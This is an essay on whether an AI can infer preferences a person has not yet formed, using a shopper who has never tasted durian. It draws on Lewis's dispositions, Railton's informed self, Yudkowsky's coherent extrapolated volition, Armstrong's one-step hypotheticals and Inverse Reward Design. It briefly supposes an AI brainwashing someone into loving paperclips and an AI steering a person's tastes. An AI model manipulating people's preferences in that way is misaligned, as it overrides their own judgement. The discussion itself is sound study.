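Lewis thinks C. B. Martin decisively refuted the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the example Martin published in 1994, a dead electrical wire attached to a device called an electro-fink. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the formula implies that the wire is already live. But it is dead, and it will stay dead as long as nobody tests it. The device can also work in reverse, cutting off a live wire whenever something touches it. Lewis notes that a sensitive circuit breaker does nearly the same thing.

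Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish when put to the test. A thing can also finkishly lack a disposition if the test would supply it, as with the dead wire. The shopper may likewise have no liking for durian until tasting it gives her one. It would then be true that she would enjoy durian if she tried it, but not that she already likes it.

Robert Shope had described the general mistake in 1978 and called it the conditional fallacy. People commit it when they explain what is true of something now by what would be true under some condition, and overlook that the condition might change the answer. In an example from the blog post *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006), an ideal version of a person would believe "I am ideal", but that doesn't mean the actual person ought to believe it.

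The untrained runner who needs a year's coaching to run a six-minute mile goes through the same kind of change slowly. A first taste can change someone in seconds, so the change is much easier to miss.

Lewis proposed a better formula. On his account, the shopper is disposed to enjoy durian if she now has some intrinsic property B that, together with the taste, would cause her to enjoy it if she tasted it and kept B for long enough. B must also be everything that she contributes to the cause.

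If her tongue and brain are already set up so that durian's sweetness would please her straight away, then she has B and is already disposed to enjoy the fruit. But suppose she could enjoy it only after she had stopped minding the smell, and only eating durian would bring this about. Her liking for sweet, creamy food would still be part of the cause, but another part would be missing until she ate some. Lewis required B to be complete to exclude such cases, so by this formula she is not yet disposed to enjoy durian. This also makes it harder to derive a liking for durian from her general tastes.

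Even someone who already has the disposition may enjoy the fruit for another reason. Lewis imagines a glass that, when struck, loses the property that made it fragile and gains a different one that also makes it fragile. It then breaks because of the new property. In the same way, a man whose sweet tooth would have been enough to make him love durian might first eat it with his girlfriend's parents, and love it only because they made him feel welcome.

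The encyclopedia also reports that Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the old formula. They would say that the wire, with the device attached, is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but lacks a disposition to do so when no such device is around. By the same reasoning, the shopper already likes durian, even if the first taste has to change her a little.

Lewis answers that a thing's dispositions depend on what the thing itself is like. An exact copy of the wire without the device is plainly dead, so the original is dead too. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the dangerous person is the brother. This answer seems right when something outside the shopper would change her preference. If she would love durian only because a charming host served it, that would be more a fact about the host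 than about her. The answer is less convincing when the change would come from her own capacity to get used to smells, because an exact copy of her would have that capacity as well. In that case the disposition is her own, but it is a disposition to form a preference.

The argument shows that a correct forecast of her enjoyment can't settle whether a first taste of durian creates the liking or she had it already. It doesn't prove that the taste creates the liking. Lewis accepts that the old formula is a good rough guide, since most things that would break if struck are already fragile.

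Simonson's rejoinder, *Regarding Inherent Preferences*, takes the discovery view. It assumes that how much a person will like chilli peppers is largely settled before she first tastes them, though the context may mask her liking. Philosophers use "mask" for cases like that of a packed glass, where the packing stops the glass from breaking but leaves it just as fragile. If the context only masks her taste, an AI should look past the context. But if the first taste creates her preference, as an electro-fink makes a dead wire live when something touches it, there is no earlier preference for the AI to infer.

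### Telling a discovered taste from a created one

The best evidence that a preference already existed is that it turns out the same regardless of how, and in what order, the person encounters the option. A person can taste durian for the first time only once, so an experimenter would have to compare different people. Some could first eat it with enthusiastic friends and others alone, some before mango and others after it. A month later, everyone would eat the same plain piece. If the people who first ate it with friends still liked it more, the first occasion would have helped create their preference. Finding no difference would be evidence against this, though opposite effects on different people could cancel out. Using identical twins would improve the comparison.

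Ariely and colleagues tested whether the order of suggested payments affects how much people ask to be paid for listening to noises. They asked 44 students about three different noises, suggesting payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. By the last noise, everyone had seen the same three amounts, yet the students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had started at 10 asked for 45. If people had a price in mind for each noise, the order should have made no difference.

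Passing such a test would still not prove that the liking existed beforehand. An electro-fink makes a dead wire live when someone touches it, whoever they are and whatever order people touch it in. Durian might create the same liking in the shopper on any occasion. Ruling this out would require evidence from before she eats it, such as a sign that her brain would respond with pleasure to the first mouthful without learning anything.

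This last difference hardly matters when an AI is deciding whether to suggest durian but, as before, it does matter if the AI is going to treat her refusal as a mistake about her own tastes.

### Whether an AI has anything to check its answer against

Some people who work on AI alignment have reached similar conclusions by a different argument. One argument is that a human being is a cluster of atoms, not an idealised agent, so preferences appear only when someone describes those atoms with a simplified model of a person. On this view, once designers have chosen the model and a procedure for learning from it, there are no "actual preferences" left for the AI to check its answer against. The designers can at most try to model people the way people want to be modelled.

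As it stands, this argument proves too much, since it would also imply that a thermometer can't be wrong because no single atom has a temperature. A model in which the shopper likes paying extra for peanuts is a bad one, and she would say so if asked.

The argument is much stronger for options where her behaviour and feelings don't indicate a preference. In the earlier worked example, tasting X would show which forecast was right. But if people construct such preferences on the spot, tasting it would not show which hypothesis had been true of her the day before, because neither was. The AI would still be accountable, since she can complain about the dinner, regret it or object to how the AI describes her.

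A related complaint is that people who work on AI safety think too much about discovering our preferences and too little about creating them. It is made alongside the suggestion that all human preferences are passing flashes of good or bad feeling towards some idea. One reply is that people do sometimes have to create their values, but most people who tried living in both the country and a city would clearly prefer one, and their preference wouldn't depend much on the path they took. That may be right about noise and fresh air. But someone who starts in the city makes friends there, and may later find the country lonely because she misses them, which wouldn't have happened if she had started in the country.

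Psychologists have already had to think about what to do if asking people what they want helps create the answer. Slovic describes a proposal that designers of surveys that put a money value on wetlands or clean air should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", helping people build a value they can defend. The philosopher D. MacLean saw a danger in this for medicine. If doctors help construct the preferences their patients act on, they need to do it consciously and without dominating the patient, which is harder than giving information and waiting for a decision.

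An AI that asks the shopper about durian is in much the same position as the doctor. If the shopper has no preference yet, the AI can't go against one by steering her, but that doesn't make steering her acceptable. She still has an interest in enjoying her dinner and in making up her own mind.

### People do not construct preferences from nothing

The main reply to the construction view is that people rarely construct a preference from nothing, as Hoeffler and Ariely say. Ariely and colleagues could raise or lower the price people asked for listening to a noise, but whatever number people started with, they asked for more money to hear a longer noise, and in similar proportions. Respondents who had never heard of a law judged it by their existing loyalties, so an AI that knew how they voted might have predicted some of their answers. Researchers may also have overstated how much people construct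 their preferences. According to Kivetz and colleagues, this is one of Simonson's main arguments, and he says researchers often chose methods to make the effects appear.

This reply refutes the strongest version of the view, that an AI has nothing to infer. Even if the shopper has no preference about durian, the AI can learn what she enjoys, what disgusts her and how she usually decides about a new food. If people like her tend to form the same preference in the same circumstances, the AI may predict hers quite accurately.

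But the reply shows only that she has the materials for a preference and a regular way of making one, not that she has the preference now. Even if the reply is right, the circumstances, including how the AI presents the fruit, could still affect what she comes to prefer.

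## The view that informed reflection decides

Suppose the shopper has no preference about durian until she tastes it. On a fourth view, an AI can still infer her idealised preference, meaning what she would want after full information and careful reflection, and this is the preference that counts. She need not have it today. It has authority because it is based on better information than the preferences she does have.

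Philosophers developed this view as an account of what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no desire for pineapple although he would love the taste. He says that eating some could still benefit him. A defender of the view can therefore agree that the shopper doesn't already like durian and still say that it would be good for her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, includes ideal preferences among the things designers might align an AI with, alongside instructions, intentions and the preferences people reveal by choosing.

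### Railton's fully informed self

Peter Railton proposed an influential version in 1986. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states it roughly like this:

x is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want x.

The informed self knows the facts about every option and what each would be like for her. The definition says "want her to want" because the informed self and the actual person are in different positions. For example, an informed self who already knows how everything tastes doesn't need a free sample, but may well want the shopper to want one.

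This account handles unconceived options more easily than the other views do. A player's informed self understands what a motion-sensing controller is and knows how swinging one feels, even if nobody has invented one yet, so it can have an opinion on her behalf. That opinion doesn't have to follow from anything she already cares about.

Railton also wanted a person's good to suit her in particular, which is why the adviser is a version of her and not a panel of fruit experts. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) quotes him as saying that what is valuable for someone must connect with what she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive".

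The philosopher David Enoch questions why better information should give a desire more authority. He compares informing a person's desires to checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no need to check the battery. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve them first, unless one tacitly believes there is an independent fact for them to get right.

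Sobel answers that an uninformed desire is for the option as the person falsely imagines it. When the shopper turns down durian, she is rejecting a fruit that tastes the way durian smells, which isn't the fruit she is being offered. This answer justifies assuming that her informed self knows how durian tastes. The best-known AI version of the view also makes that self cleverer and kinder, which the answer doesn't obviously justify.

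### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI's initial goal should be to work out what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and to act where those wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his "volition" is for box B. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code he would want a friendly AI to have. Fred would need years of education to form an opinion, and different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. But even Fred as he is now wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system in paperclips, though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. That preference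 follows from concerns he already has, so the middle position covers it too. Only the question about the code requires an idealised Fred, and its answer is much less certain.

Yudkowsky suggests rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. The shopper's preference for the cheaper peanuts has almost no distance, because she would agree as soon as she saw the packet. An inferred preference about durian might have more, because she might argue about it for some time.

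As distance and spread grow, the AI should stop acting on predicted approval well before it stops heeding predicted objections. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky writes that this may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the same essay, he demotes these rules to possible additions. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

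He is stricter with human helpers, who he thinks shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because their extrapolations are unreliable and people like meddling in each other's lives. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. A shopping assistant that mistakes a dislike of a smell for a dislike of a taste is in the same position as a human helper.

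### One-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested a much smaller idealisation in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. The AI estimates how a person would respond to a brief prompt about something she hasn't considered, such as a question from a friend or an item on television. She only has to picture the situation and judge it. One of his examples is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a tribe of them today. He calls this "the very first tentative step of CEV", since the AI estimates what she would think on first meeting a new problem, without supposing that she is any smarter.

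The prompts are short so that they barely change her. The AI also treats each prompt as if it were the first in some period, perhaps a week. Nobody could ask her so many questions under those conditions, so the AI has to predict most of her answers.

*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) explains the precaution with someone's attitude to a violin. A real questioner could ask one or perhaps two questions before the attitude changed and tainted the later answers. A commenter asks whether the original answers are the tainted ones instead. The challenge is fair, because someone who has thought about her violin for an hour may better understand what it means to her. Armstrong accepts that one-step hypotheticals partly reveal preferences and partly force people to choose. He expects the answers to vary with phrasing and timing, though not at random.

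Armstrong also found a case where the method fails. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, he imagines that he wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but falsely believes he will still want apples. An AI that asks him today about tomorrow's fruit gets the wrong answer. He calls this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time. In theory, a higher-level preference, such as wanting to follow his different tastes at different times, could rescue the method, but the AI would still have to find out that he will want oranges tomorrow.

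Durian raises the same difficulty. A short question can't convey the taste to the shopper, so she will answer based on the smell. The AI could predict how she would judge durian after eating it, but Armstrong is wary of treating such a judgement as the genuine preference. In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, he considers what someone would want if they became poor. They don't have that preference now and may never have it, and it might depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment had made them poor.

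### Whether one mind could compare everything

Railton's informed self has to know what every option is like from the inside. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. If the informed self lives through the options one after another and remembers them all, it can't experience every possible first kiss as a first kiss, because the earlier kisses change what the next one is like. If it instead forgets each experience before the next, it gets each one fresh, but its verdicts at different stages may conflict, and the account then needs a way to choose between them.

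Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of this argument, replies that the argument demands a judge who never errs. Perhaps no judge could compare all possible lives perfectly, but any moral system would face impossible cases if we required perfection. A commenter adds that a theory may leave some lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some cases undecided. Under both replies, we can still make the easy comparisons. For example, nobody needs a perfect judge to rank a day with a good book above a day of being beaten up.

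Anton Tupa offers another reply. He thinks an adviser could assess a life accurately without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Similarly, an AI could forecast the shopper's reaction from her genes without tasting durian. But the AI is forecasting her verdict, and the difficulty Sobel raises is that she might not have a single one.

Connie Rosati raised two objections in 1995. According to Kurt Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, the first is that a person may not care what her informed self wants. A blunt person's informed self, for example, must feel for her friends to understand how her bluntness hurts them, but if she lacks that empathy, its advice may not move her. Norlin compares such a person to someone who hates chocolate and needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self tells her to.

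The shopper could say the same about an imaginary durian-lover. But Sobel sees nothing alienating in a parent's "try it, you might like it", and notes that people happily ask locals which restaurants are good. He seems right about food, where a person usually hopes to enjoy the result and can find out quickly. His reply is weaker when a person's character would change in a way she would now regard as a loss. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the informed self by counting a person's ideals among her motivations, so the informed self need not ignore the kind of person she hopes to be.

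Rosati's second objection is that no single adviser could fully appreciate very different lives. Someone who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would adapt so completely to each that she would have no independent personality with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. The objection also has much less force for ice cream, because a person's tastes would be the same after eating liquorice ice cream as after eating peach. If durian is like that, an informed self can compare it with other fruit. But if the first mouthful creates the liking it was meant to test, Rosati's problem arises on a small scale even when choosing a dessert.

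### Whether actual desires are enough

In 1999 the philosopher Mark Murphy went further and argued that the best response to such criticisms is to give up idealised information altogether, because the usual arguments for it don't give adequate reason to appeal to what people would want if they had it. Many philosophers disagree, because actual desires are often misinformed. Heathwood notes that James Griffin called this objection to actual-desire theories "overwhelming".

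Heathwood also prefers actual desires, and one of his examples applies them to an unconsidered option. Lois, a museum visitor, has never thought about whether she would like a dinosaur to eat her. Being eaten would still be bad for her, because she would intensely want it to stop while it was happening and would lose the chance to satisfy her later desires. Neither reason requires a prior preference about dinosaurs. Similarly, if the shopper tastes durian, comes to crave it and then gets more, she benefits because she satisfies a desire she actually has at the time.

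Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks only attraction matters for well-being. If you let a friend have the last slice of pizza while still longing for it yourself, you did what you chose to do, but you didn't get what you were attracted to. Similarly, a shopper who finishes her durian to please her host gives an AI little evidence that the durian was good for her.

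This approach avoids imaginary advisers, but it requires the AI to predict which attractions she will come to have before she tastes durian. Some of those attractions may depend on what the AI serves her.

### Many ways to idealise

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith asks which idealisation should decide. People's beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, so a designer can't simply add knowledge and leave a separate set of values unchanged. On the informed-reflection view, a person's values just *are* whatever the idealisation procedure produces, so nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved them.

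In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Today he would call that brainwashing, but if his informed self has read the novel, that self will call it insight. Even reading everything may not settle the matter, because the values he ends up with could depend on the order in which he reads.

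A person could choose the procedure for reflection that he now favours, but he may be torn between procedures or favour a bad one. Choosing the procedure his idealised self would favour is circular, because what that self favours depends on the procedure that produced it. For example, an AI that brainwashed him into loving paperclips could easily leave him grateful for the brainwashing.

The best replies do not depend on finding one perfect procedure. Carlsmith suggests accepting a lot of vagueness and relying on what most plausible versions of a person agree about. For example, his own idealised selves may disagree about much, but probably none of them would want to eat bricks or torture cats.

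A commenter on the essay proposes "little baby steps", in which each slightly improved self approves the next. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing, and Murphy conceded that a more modest requirement might avoid Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Shemmer argues that a person's informed self can reasonably want her to want something only if it could give her good grounds for wanting it. Its advice therefore depends on what it could reliably tell her. It could describe a motion-sensing controller well enough for her to want one. It could also tell the shopper that many people who hate the smell of durian love the taste, but it couldn't tell the shopper what the taste is like.

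These smaller idealisations suit an AI better because the person can check each step. The order of the steps still matters, though, because someone has to choose the first one.

### Durian first or cherimoya first

Suppose the shopper has tasted neither durian nor cherimoya, a sweet, custardy fruit with a mild smell. If she tries cherimoya first, she learns to love gentle flavours, and durian then disgusts her. If she tries durian first, she gets over the smell and loves the fruit, and cherimoya seems pleasant but dull. In either case she ends up with the same facts and has tasted both. Her likings, with no fruit counting as 0, are:

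| What she tastes first | Durian | Cherimoya |
|---|---|---|
| Cherimoya | −1 | 3 |
| Durian | 3 | 1 |

Sobel describes a careful ice cream test in which the taster cleanses her palate between flavours, is equally hungry for each one and tries them in varying orders. If these controls removed the difference, the AI could accept the result as her informed preference. Suppose instead that the difference remains and each set of likings lasts for years.

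Railton's definition then gives two fully informed selves and no reason to favour one of them. The AI could use it to conclude that the shopper could come to like cherimoya either way, but not to decide which fruit is better for her. By Sobel's 1994 argument, no informed self can have tasted both fruits first, so the AI should conclude that either could suit her and leave the two unranked. Rosati would deny that either informed self is an independent judge, since its tastes came from the order in which it tried the fruits. Rosati would probably have the AI ask what the shopper cares about when she is calm and has the ordinary information available to her.

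Armstrong's AI would predict which fruit she would choose if given a short description of both. She would probably choose cherimoya, and the AI would record that as her present judgement, without assuming she already has either of the likings she might develop later.

Murphy and Heathwood would ignore what the two imaginary selves want. An AI following Heathwood's view would try to forecast the attractions she would actually have on each path and how well she could satisfy them. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* supports part of this, arguing that what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it. The cherimoya-lover's disgust at durian would then not count against a life in which she happily eats it. According to the table, tasting durian first looks slightly better because she ends up liking both fruits. But an AI that served durian first for that reason would be choosing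 her tastes for her.

An AI could also average the two results. If it gives durian-first a weight of p, durian scores 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, and cherimoya scores p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cherimoya wins when p is below two-thirds, and durian wins when it is above. The answer therefore depends on how often the AI imagines her starting with durian, and no fact about her determines how often it should.

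Relying only on the preferences that both routes produce is less safe than it looks. She likes cherimoya in either case, so the AI might serve it first, which would put her off durian for years. The self who loves durian would agree that cherimoya is pleasant but still object to being served it first.

Yudkowsky would call this "spread" and have the AI leave the options open, though he thinks humanity's extrapolated wishes should set only a few background rules and not manage details such as what someone eats. Here the AI can't keep both options open by serving the fruit that seems safe, because trying either fruit first prevents the shopper from developing the tastes she would have gained by starting with the other. Carlsmith would treat the two informed selves as advisers whom the shopper may listen to or ignore. The AI could tell her that the order matters and let her decide which fruit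 to try first.

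## The view that the AI should leave the gap open and ask

On a fifth view, when a person has no preference about an option, the AI should not try to infer one. It should record that she has no preference yet, then present the option with an honest description and an easy way to say no. An AI takes this approach when it tells the shopper that the order matters and lets her choose which fruit to try first.

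### A robot that meets lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave this view a technical form. It describes an engineer who builds a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so a robot that took her reward function literally might drive into it.

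Their robot instead treats the formula as evidence of what she wants, and only in the kind of place she had in mind when she wrote it. A list φ counts how many squares of each kind a path crosses, and a list of weights w gives the value of each kind, so a path is worth w·φ. The engineer writes down the weights w̃, while her true weights are w*. The robot assumes that she was more likely to write a formula if it would work well, by her true weights, in the training world M:

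P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average count for the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the formula which weights she might really have.

The training world contains no lava, so every path crosses zero squares of lava, and any weight the engineer puts on lava is multiplied by zero. An engineer who hated lava and one who loved it would have been equally likely to write this formula. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass from the formula, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

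Those beliefs alone won't keep it out of the lava. Suppose the direct route saves 2 points of travel but crosses one square of lava, which the robot thinks is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. On average the lava is worth 0, so the direct route still looks better by 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that maximises the average behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average weights, so all its uncertainty goes to waste. Their robot draws a sample of the weights it thinks possible and picks the path with the best worst case:

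chosen path = argmax over paths of [min over sampled w of w·φ(path)]

In the worst case the direct route is 8 points worse than the detour, so the robot goes round.

This worked reliably in simulated grid worlds where the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of ground. It also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square, as long as the engineer's formula used those measurements directly. It did much worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and her formula used those labels instead. The robot then had to find weights on the raw measurements that would produce the same behaviour, as well as work out how unsure to be about them. A robot that took the formula literally also did worse, because the software had a fair chance of labelling some of the lava as target. An assistant that files every new food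 under a kind it already knows could misjudge durian in the same way.

This sort of caution also depends on what the assistant uses as its reference point. In the earlier worked example, A is worth 1 to the shopper and X is worth either 3 or −1. If A counts as zero, X scores 2 or −2, and a cautious assistant chooses A. If X counts as zero, A scores −2 or 2, and the same assistant, with the same beliefs, chooses X. So if durian is already in her basket, a cautious assistant could leave it there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried three reference points. The average from the training world worked best, which they attributed to the test worlds being so similar to it.

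### Preferences with gaps in them

The engineer's preferences largely cover lava already, even though the robot doesn't know it. She wants her robot undamaged, so she would have objected to lava as soon as anyone mentioned it. With a fruit the person has never tried, there may be no true weight for the AI to be uncertain about, and a designer who wants to represent that absence needs a different kind of model.

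Decision theorists call a person's preferences incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor values them equally. If the shopper values a mango and a cherimoya exactly equally, taking ten cents off the mango should make her prefer it, but if her preferences between them are still incomplete, she may well not prefer either one even after the discount.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. One model it suggests gives an option a range of utilities instead of a single number. If the mango is worth 1 and the cherimoya anything from −1 to 3, the mango's value falls within the cherimoya's range, so the AI ranks neither above the other. An AI that averaged the range would get 1 and wrongly report a tie. But a range doesn't tell the AI which fruit to buy, so its designers have to add a rule for such cases, and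 the obvious rule is to ask her.

### When a new possibility comes into view

An unconceived option isn't in the model until somebody thinks of it. Standard decision theory assumes that people know every possibility from the start and only rule some out as they learn more. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) studies the opposite process, in which the list of possibilities grows. One of its examples is Columbus, who could not have counted a new continent among the possible results of his voyage.

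They prove that, under certain conditions, a person who becomes aware of something new keeps the relative probabilities of everything she had thought of before. Suppose she expects her birthday present to be a book with probability 0.6 and a board game with probability 0.4. She then hears about motion-sensing controllers and gives one a probability of 0.2. The book falls to 0.48 and the game to 0.32, so the ratio between them is still three to two. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the controller should get.

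It also doesn't determine how much she should like the controller. Karni and Vierø assume that her ranking of the old outcomes stays the same, but that ranking doesn't determine where the new one belongs. This supports leaving the gap open, since even a complete record of her preferences before she heard of the controller would not include one about it. However, they also assume that her preferences are complete at each stage, which means she has a preference about the controller as soon as she becomes aware of it. That assumption doesn't fit the shopper, who has known about durian for years without forming a preference about it.

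Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that even the old probabilities always stay in the same proportions when a person becomes aware of something new. In one example, a film-goer knows that the local cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. Because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, the film-goer expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to her than before. Preferences can probably shift in a similar way. Someone who learns that a foul-smelling fruit can taste sweet may reconsider the blue cheese.

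People can also allow for possibilities they can't yet describe. Steele and Stefánsson add a column marked "??" to the usual table of outcomes for whatever the person suspects she has missed. Suppose a policy-maker thinks that a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight would be 2 units of value better than doing nothing in every outcome she can name. She also gives a 10% chance to outcomes she can't name, and fears that in those the scheme would be 30 units worse. The scheme's expected value relative to doing nothing is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30, or −1.2, so she can reasonably reject it. But Steele and Stefánsson note that the unknown can also attract people, as when part of a film festival's appeal is discovering artists and genres they didn't know existed.

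Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, represent a person's attitude to the unknown with one number, a "utility of the unknown", which is high for people it excites and low for people it frightens. They think it "too farfetched" that anyone could have preferences about a bet that pays out some undescribed thing even when nothing new has been discovered. An AI might therefore learn from a player's choices that he enjoys surprises, without learning anything about his attitude to motion-sensing controllers.

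Steele and Stefánsson argue that if a person predicts that merely becoming aware of more possibilities will reverse one of her rankings, she should reverse it now. This principle seems to count against waiting for a preference to form, but it does not let an AI with a good forecast conclude that the shopper ought to prefer durian already. The principle concerns her own predictions, and she predicts that she will hate durian. It also applies only when nothing changes except her awareness, and a first mouthful that creates a liking changes her tastes too. The principle does give the AI a reason to tell her its forecast, since she may change her ranking herself if she believes it.

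### Valuing the opportunity instead of the preference

Welfare economists have usually judged a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult when people have no preferences about what the policy would bring. Robert Sugden proposes a different test in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). *Taking psychology seriously*, a response to the book, summarises his view as saying that each person has an interest in having more opportunity rather than less, whether or not her decisions reveal well-ordered preferences. By this test, a market that starts selling durian benefits the shopper even if she never buys any, because she may one day want some, and opportunities to satisfy preferences she doesn't have yet also count.

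Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, had already argued that measuring opportunity by what is in a person's set of options misses how open-ended opportunity is. This matters most for options no one has thought of yet, because nobody can list them. On this view, players were better off living where inventors could make and sell new kinds of controller, long before anyone could have said which kind they would like.

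An assistant that quietly drops durian from the search results takes an opportunity away from the shopper, however good its forecast that she won't buy any. That seems right, and it explains why people dislike finding out that software has hidden things from them, even things they didn't want. But the criterion gives clear answers only when one menu contains everything on the other and more. It doesn't settle whether to list durian or cherimoya first, because each order closes off something the other leaves open. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of psychology. A longer menu also takes longer to read, and people use assistants largely to avoid that reading.

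### Aiming at good assistance

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't aim at preferences at all. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and do so differently as their circumstances change. A person has many sets of preferences over the years, so an AI needs some further standard for deciding which of them to serve. Giving her more information helps if she is still learning what she likes, but not if her informed preferences drift or she changes them on purpose, as people do when they practise an art to appreciate it better.

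The paper does accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how they weigh quality against cost, as with the peanuts. But a shopper can know exactly how much extra she would pay for a better taste and still have no idea how durian tastes, so her preferences can have gaps even when she is buying groceries.

The paper proposes the ideal of a good assistant, instead of preferences, as the target for AI. Such an assistant recognizes how little it knows and doesn't extend a person's preferences from one context to another without good reason. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also leaves room for her values to develop, without manipulating them. Designers who followed this proposal would need a standard for treating someone who has no view about durian,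 instead of a number for her preference. The paper argues that society should settle such standards collectively.

This proposal describes what people want from an assistant better than any reward function does, but it still relies on a theory of preference. An assistant needs some account of what follows from a person's existing concerns to see that "she'll want the cheaper peanuts" is a safe extrapolation and "she'll love durian" is not. The middle position is meant to supply that account. Most researchers haven't adopted anything like the proposal. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

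### What an AI that holds back would miss

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. If the engineer never thought of gold either, the robot has the same beliefs about gold as about lava, so it must avoid both. Planning for the worst case also ignores how unlikely that case is. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that X is worth 3 to the shopper and 10% sure that it is worth −1. On average X is worth 2.6, but the assistant will still buy A, which is worth 1, as long as the bad case appears in its sample. The shopper would keep missing foods she would enjoy.

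But a robot can leave a gap open without avoiding the unfamiliar option, because it can ask about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the key to the problem will be using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. With two questions, the robot would have learned that she hates lava and is fond of gold.

An assistant can't ask about everything, though. If a supermarket sells 30,000 products and each question takes five seconds, the shopper will spend nearly 42 hours answering. The AI has to choose which products to mention, and the sensible way to choose is to guess what she might like. So it seems the AI must infer her preferences before she says anything, which this view was supposed to avoid.

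Defenders of the view should admit that they need forecasts, but they can still distinguish between using a forecast to choose a question and using it as the answer. If the AI asks about durian because it thinks she might like some, her reply can correct it, whereas if it puts durian in her basket, she has to notice and object. Products the AI never mentions are harder cases, because she gets no question through which to correct the forecast. The AI can reduce this problem by sometimes mentioning products it doesn't expect her to like (the robot in the assistive bandit explores for a similar reason), and by leaving the full list where she can browse it.

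How the AI asks also matters. The price students asked for listening to a noise depended on the first number they saw, so there may be no perfectly neutral way to ask someone who has no preference yet. "Fair terms" therefore has to mean something more modest than neutrality, which is that the AI tells her about the smell as well as the taste and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. Another good test is whether the AI could tell her why it brought up durian today without making her feel tricked.

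Sometimes the AI can't ask, because the person is unconscious or not yet born, or because the decision can't wait. It may still act on what follows from her existing concerns, so the household robot can remove the scorpion while she sleeps. If those concerns don't settle the matter, it should usually do whatever leaves her the most choice later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a version of their robot that tries to stay where it is when it is very unsure. That is a good rule in a grid world where nothing else moves, but a patient can lose the chance of treatment if no one acts.

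### Asking, offering and waiting

An AI that has found a gap can ask about the option, offer a trial of it, or wait.

| | What it costs her | What it can settle | Whether she can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | A few seconds of attention | Whether she wants an unnoticed option, or wants to try an untried one | Mostly, though she can't forget an idea once she has heard it |
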